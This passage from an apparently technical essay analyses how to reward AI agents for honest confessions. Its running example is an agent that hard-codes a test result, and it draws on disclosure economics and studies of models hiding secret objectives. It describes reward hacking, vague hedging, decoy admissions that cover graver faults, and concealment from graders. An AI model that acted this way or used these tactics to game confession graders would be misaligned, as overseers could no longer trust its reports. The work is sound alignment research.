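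*ClaimDiff-RL*'s judge uses a better rule, counting a hedge as an error only when the image shows the answer. For a confession, the equivalent of the image is the record that the model could still read when it wrote the confession. The designer can test the reward by removing part of that record from some runs. A well-trained model should name the line when it can read the file and say that it does not know when it can't. If it is equally definite in both conditions, and often wrong in the second, the reward has taught it to hide its uncertainty.

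## How to require evidence the grader can check

A bonus for correct details works only as well as the grader can tell which details are correct. The designer can therefore give credit for an admission only if it includes evidence the grader can check. This requirement lowers the reward for hedging and makes the grader more likely to accept a specific, true admission.

### What an admission has to contain

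Under a workable version of the rule, an admission earns credit only if it states:

- what the model did
- which instruction or objective this broke
- where it happened, by file and line or by step in the transcript
- a check that the grader can run, with the result to expect if the admission is true

An admission that lacks any one of these does not raise the confession's reward. The table applies this rule to three ways the postage agent could describe line 14.

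| Required part | Full admission | "Some shortcuts" | "Compatibility value" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Returns a fixed 41.50 for a 12-kilogram parcel | Missing | Returns a fixed 41.50 for a 12-kilogram parcel |
| Instruction broken | Price every parcel by the table of rates | Missing | Missing |
| Place | Line 14 | Missing | Line 14 |
| Check | Delete line 14 and run test 5, which should now fail with 38.00 | Missing | Missing |

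Only the full admission earns credit. The "compatibility value" is specific enough to earn a bonus for detail, but it doesn't identify a broken instruction, so it gets no credit here.

The check must be able to fail if the confession is false. "Open the pricing file" would succeed whether or not the agent had hard-coded anything. The grader should also run the check itself, on a copy of the files, because a script from the model could print "fault confirmed" without testing the code.

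A false admission can also have all four parts. For example, the agent could claim that it changed test 5 and suggest comparing the test file with the user's copy. The grader would find no change and could reject the claim in seconds.

A model that has really forgotten a detail can often still give the grader a way to check its confession. Suppose the agent remembers hard-coding one test but not which one. It can tell the grader to add a gram to the weight in each test and look for a price that drops. The function returns 41.50 at 12 kilograms but about 38.00 at 12.001, which shows that 41.50 is hard-coded. The grader should therefore accept the narrowest location the model can give, as long as the check works.

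### How evidence changes the break-even

The requirement affects two numbers in the break-even formula. The table keeps the reward for an accepted admission at 1 and the penalty for a rejected one at 3.

| | Without the requirement | With the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for hedging | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Break-even probability | 0.90 | 0.775 |
| Chance that the grader accepts a true admission about line 14 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
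| Average reward for that admission | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Either change alone would make naming the line the better choice. With an 85% chance of acceptance, the specific admission earns 0.40, compared with 0.10 for hedging. With a 95% chance, it earns 0.80, which is more than hedging earns even if a hedge is worth 0.60.

The rule only ties the hedge's reward to the reward for silence, so setting the hedge at 0.10 requires lowering both. In the matched-confession test, the invented grader gave "Fully complied" an average of 0.40 on the faulty file because it detected the omitted fault only 30% of the time. If the designer cuts the hedge to 0.10 but leaves silence at 0.40, the model will learn to stay silent, and the specific admission will have to beat 0.40, which puts the break-even at 0.85. To bring silence down to 0.10 as well, the grader would have to detect 45% of omissions, or deduct 2 instead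 of 1 for each one it detects.

The designer should test the assumption that acceptance rises. Barak and colleagues argue that a fault is easy to verify once the model has pointed it out, but a longer admission also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If each of the four parts is right 97% of the time and the grader rejects the whole admission for any mistake, it will accept only 89% of them. A wrong line number should reduce the model's reward only slightly if the check still confirms the fault.

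### Rewards for evidence in other training

Several recent training methods reward a model for its evidence as well as its answer. None deals with confessions, but they address problems a confession grader would also have.

*EvidenceRL* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for rewarding correct outcomes even when the reasoning behind them is unsupported, and instead rewards each claim's consistency with the evidence. A postage agent might similarly be correct in admitting that it hard-coded a test, but only because agents often do it, without having checked the file. The admission would be of little use, because the agent would say the same about a clean file.

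A model can also cite everything. *Veri-R1* (2025), which trains a model to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, uses a score that makes this a poor strategy. It scores the model's evidence by dividing the number of correctly cited items by the number of items in either the model's list or the correct list. Suppose the correct evidence for the postage fault is line 14 and the instruction about the table of rates. Citing exactly those two earns 1, and citing line 14 alone earns 0.5. Citing the instruction and all 212 lines of the file earns 2/213, or about 0.01.

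*Veri-R1* also gives the full reward for a verdict only when the model has found all the correct evidence. It exempts the verdict "not enough information", because such cases often have no explicit evidence to find. The exemption is reasonable for claims about documents, but in a confession grader it would let a model avoid the evidence requirement by hedging.

The grader may accept an admission too easily because it is coherent. *MARCH* (2026) warns that verifiers tend to check whether a response is coherent instead of whether the sources support it. In its method, one model breaks a response into claims, and another answers the corresponding questions from the source documents without seeing the response. For the postage task, the second model would see the code, but not the admission, and answer the question "What does the function return for 12 kilograms if line 14 is deleted?" An answer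 of 38.00 would confirm the admission.

The method in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) first trains a model on questions that the supplied documents can answer, rewarding citations that support the answer. It also rewards declining questions that the documents can't answer. A designer could likewise begin with runs where the evidence is in the record, then add runs where it is missing and the right response is to say so. This fits Bottman and Oblomkov's finding that a model keeps giving honest answers more reliably under a harsher reward if it has already learned to give them.

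### Why a sceptical reader gets full disclosure

Demanding evidence can draw out the truth. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) independently showed that sellers will reveal what they know if buyers assume the worst about anything left out.

Jiang (2025) gives a simple example in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides. A manager wants to sell a firm for as much as possible. Its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the manager can prove the true value or say nothing. If buyers pay the average of ½ when a manager says nothing, every manager whose firm is worth more than ½ will prove it. The remaining firms are worth between 0 and ½, so buyers pay only ¼ for them, and managers whose firms are worth more than ¼ start to disclose. The price for undisclosed firms then falls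 to ⅛ and keeps falling until everyone discloses.

Being vague works no better than staying silent. In Milgrom's model, a salesman's report can be as vague as he likes but never false. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much, so a salesman who can show that his product is better than that will do so.

Unlike the salesman, a confessing model does not lose confession reward for having behaved worse, but a vague confession can still earn it the credit due to a complete one. The grader should therefore assume that a vague admission leaves out the most serious fault consistent with its wording. "Some shortcuts" would be true of an agent that had deleted all five tests, so the grader should score it as failing to disclose that deletion. An agent that hard-coded one test then scores higher by saying so. Buyers become sceptical by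 thinking about the seller's motives, but a grader may need this rule in its instructions.

The result holds only under conditions that a confession grader rarely meets. Jiang's conditions are that disclosure costs nothing and that the market knows the manager always has the information. Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The postage agent doesn't meet the first condition, because even at a 95% chance of acceptance, disclosure loses it 0.20 on average to the grader's mistakes. A grader that misses most omissions also can't verify that a confession is complete.

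### When the reader cannot tell what the speaker knows

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their firm's earnings. One of the explanations is that outsiders do not know whether a manager has any evidence, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) build on this explanation in *Disclosure and Choice*.

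Even a little doubt of this kind protects a good deal of concealment. Suppose that a share *q* of the managers in Jiang's example can prove their firm's value and the rest have no evidence. Let *x* be the price of a silent firm. The silent firms are those without evidence, worth ½ on average, and those with proof of a value below *x*, worth *x*/2 on average. Setting *x* equal to the average for the whole group gives

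*x* = √(1 − *q*)/(1 + √(1 − *q*)).

Because values are spread evenly, *x* is also the share of informed managers who stay silent.

| Managers with evidence | Informed managers who hide it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 96% | 17% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

The managers who hide their evidence are the ones with the worst news, so the last few percentage points matter most.

In confession training, the manager without evidence corresponds to a model that lacks information about what it did, because it has lost part of its record or never detected its mistake. A model that can recall line 14 can write the same "I am not sure".

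In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A grader can be more certain than investors, because the developer can log what the model was able to read when it confessed. If the log shows that the agent could read the pricing file, the grader can reject "I don't know whether I hard-coded a test" and score it as an omission.

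The agent should also have the time and tools to reread its work before it confesses. Otherwise, a rule that doesn't penalize the agent for leaving out problems it didn't know about rewards it for not looking for them.

The sceptical reading does not suit faults that come from real confusion. The postage agent misread the rates and may not know why an 11-kilogram parcel gets the wrong price. If the grader scores its silence as hiding a serious fault, the agent can improve its score only by guessing at faults. The grader should apply the harsh score only when it can confirm from the log that the model had evidence of the fault.

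Higher penalties for withholding can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who owes damages if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages are larger or discovery is more likely, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset that comes with no information. A confessing model pays its reader no compensation, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to measure the effect of an omission penalty before relying on the penalty.

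### Training on tasks with known loopholes

A designer can satisfy most of the conditions for full disclosure by building tasks whose loopholes are known in advance. The postage task could include a test that invites hard-coding and a program that prices a hundred other parcels and searches the code for the expected output. The grader can then determine whether the agent used the loophole and on which line, so it can recognize both true details and missing ones.

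Suppose the grader catches every omission on these tasks and gives −1 to both silence and vague admissions about a loophole the agent used. With a penalty of 3 for a rejected admission, a specific admission breaks even at a 50% chance of acceptance, compared with 90% under an ordinary grader that gives 0.6 for a hedge. An admission with a 60% chance of acceptance would then be worth making.

This can change the model's behaviour on other tasks only if it can't tell them from the loophole tasks. If a fifth of its faulty runs are on loophole tasks and it can't tell which, a hedge earns 0.28 on average and the break-even over all runs is 0.82. If it can tell, it does best by being specific on the loophole tasks and hedging elsewhere, where the break-even is still 0.90.

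Barak and colleagues see an advantage in the grader not needing ground-truth labels. Confession training can then cover all the tasks used in reinforcement learning, so the model doesn't learn to confess accurately only in settings that look like safety tests. The reader who raised the tampering objection thought that honesty about planted faults might generalize well in roughly human-level AIs, for the same reasons that instruction-following does, but that relying on this generalization could be a serious problem with models that scheme competently.

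Some evidence suggests that training a model to admit errors carries over to unfamiliar settings. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, wrongly in half the cases, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a second objective, such as sharing the user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep that objective secret. When they asked directly, the trained model admitted to the objective nearly every time it had one and almost never claimed one when it didn't, while the original model always denied having one.

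The training generalized less reliably to disclosing details. Li and colleagues divided each secret objective into three details and asked a fixed series of questions. The trained model revealed all the details on one task but only 28% on the worst, while the original model revealed none. So a model trained to admit planted faults can also admit unfamiliar ones but still be vague about what they were.

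The experiment tests loophole training only indirectly. The model was trained to imitate examples instead of to earn a reward, and it could reread the secret in its prompt. The training also made the model less obedient in general. Its compliance with system instructions fell from 72% to 61% in a test where they conflicted with the user's. Disobedience may therefore explain some of the candour, although Li and colleagues doubt that it was the main cause.

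In one variation, the model learned to admit errors that the researchers had placed in its context, but not to produce them, and it revealed no details on any task. In a loophole task, the agent should therefore actually use the loophole, instead of receiving a doctored transcript and an instruction to confess to it.

The other variation used hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call these answers wrong, which was true but not what it believed, removed most of the benefit, and training it to say what it believed restored much of that benefit. Punishing a model for not admitting to a planted fault it never noticed could do similar harm. Hard-coding is a good choice of loophole because nobody accidentally writes a line that returns 41.50 for exactly 12 kilograms.

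The designer can test whether the training generalizes by leaving out whole types of loophole and then testing the model on them. For example, a model trained on hard-coded and altered tests could be given a task where the answers are in a file it was told not to open. Faults that arise naturally and that auditors discover later are an even better test, but most will be mild, because developers can only audit faults their models commit.

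### A minor fault in place of a grave one

An evidence requirement can lead an agent to confess a minor problem and omit a serious one. Suppose the agent has given a variable a misleading name and has also tampered with a measurement. The grader will accept the admission about the name 99% of the time and the one about the tampering 80% of the time. If an accepted admission earns 1 and a rejected one loses 3, the expected scores are 0.96 and 0.20. If the grader averages the scores, admitting the tampering as well lowers the agent's expected score from 0.96 to 0.58, so the agent does best by documenting the misleading name and leaving out the tampering.

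Milgrom found the same kind of selection when a buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one reported. A grader that reads only three admissions will probably see the three that are easiest to support.

Li and colleagues tested something similar by giving the model an innocent second objective to mention if questioning exposed it. Their trained model mentioned this decoy in 10–32% of interrogations, but on three of the four tasks it revealed as much about the real objective as it had without the decoy. They also forced Claude Sonnet 4, without this training, to begin its answer with words like "My secret objective is". It revealed everything when it had no decoy, but when given one, it mentioned the decoy in at least 97% of interrogations and revealed 40–48% fewer details about the real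 objective on three of the tasks. A grader that demands at least one admission in every confession may likewise get whichever admission is most convenient for the model.

On a loophole task, the grader can withhold credit for other admissions until the model has described the loophole it used. On other tasks, the grader should add the scores for separate faults instead of averaging them. A bonus for the most serious admission can make up for the lower chance that the grader will accept it.

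A second model could also look for faults that the confession left out. Ben-Porath and colleagues analyze a challenger who gains when the observer thinks less of the agent, and who therefore reveals the bad results that the agent would hide. Here, the second model would be the challenger, and it would earn a reward for each serious fault it found missing from the confession, with the same four parts required as evidence. Without that requirement, it would have an incentive to make vague accusations.

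### What evidence cannot reach

Motives are hard to document. In the sandbagging evaluation, a model could have pointed to each wrong answer but not to the intention behind it. A grader could test for that intention by rerunning a sample of the tasks without the threat of non-deployment, but doing so for every admission would require many extra runs.

Some faults leave no evidence for the grader to check. An agent may have seen a better method and not bothered with it, or failed to consider a case it knew was important. With complete logs, the grader can confirm that the agent skipped a required step, such as opening the rate table for foreign parcels, but not what the agent considered and never wrote down.

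The requirement also discourages the agent from reporting honest suspicions it can't test. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that its function misprices parcels above 30 kilograms, but has no way to check. Confessing without hedging would earn −1.4 on average, and a hedged confession would earn nothing because it has no evidence. The agent will therefore leave the suspicion out, even though the reader in the earlier example wanted to hear about anything at least 25% likely.

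### A separate field for suspicions

The designer can give unproven suspicions their own field in the confession. Each entry would state a possible fault, the reason for suspecting it, the missing evidence, and a probability. The list of uncertainties and conflicts in OpenAI's format could serve as this field.

This field gives a model an incentive to hedge. The agent could move line 14 into it and write "the function may contain a fixed value, 60%". If an entry earns a flat reward, that reward replaces *v* in the break-even formula. Even with an 85% chance of acceptance, the agent still does better by documenting line 14 as an admission when the flat reward is 0.10, but not when it is 0.50. The grader should also check the log and score a suspicion as an omission if the model could have settled it by opening its own files.

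Another problem with a flat reward is that twenty entries at 0.10 would earn twice as much as the best single admission. Scoring each probability against the base rate for that fault removes most of the gain, since an entry that only repeats the base rate earns nothing. This works only if someone eventually learns whether the fault occurred. The grader should neither reward nor penalize suspicions that nobody can resolve, so that the model is free to mention them but isn't trained to.

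The developer should never count entries in this field as confessions when reporting how often a model confesses. The developer should also track the share of suspicions that the model could have confirmed or ruled out by checking its own record. If that share rises during training, the model is moving its admissions into this field because they need no proof there.
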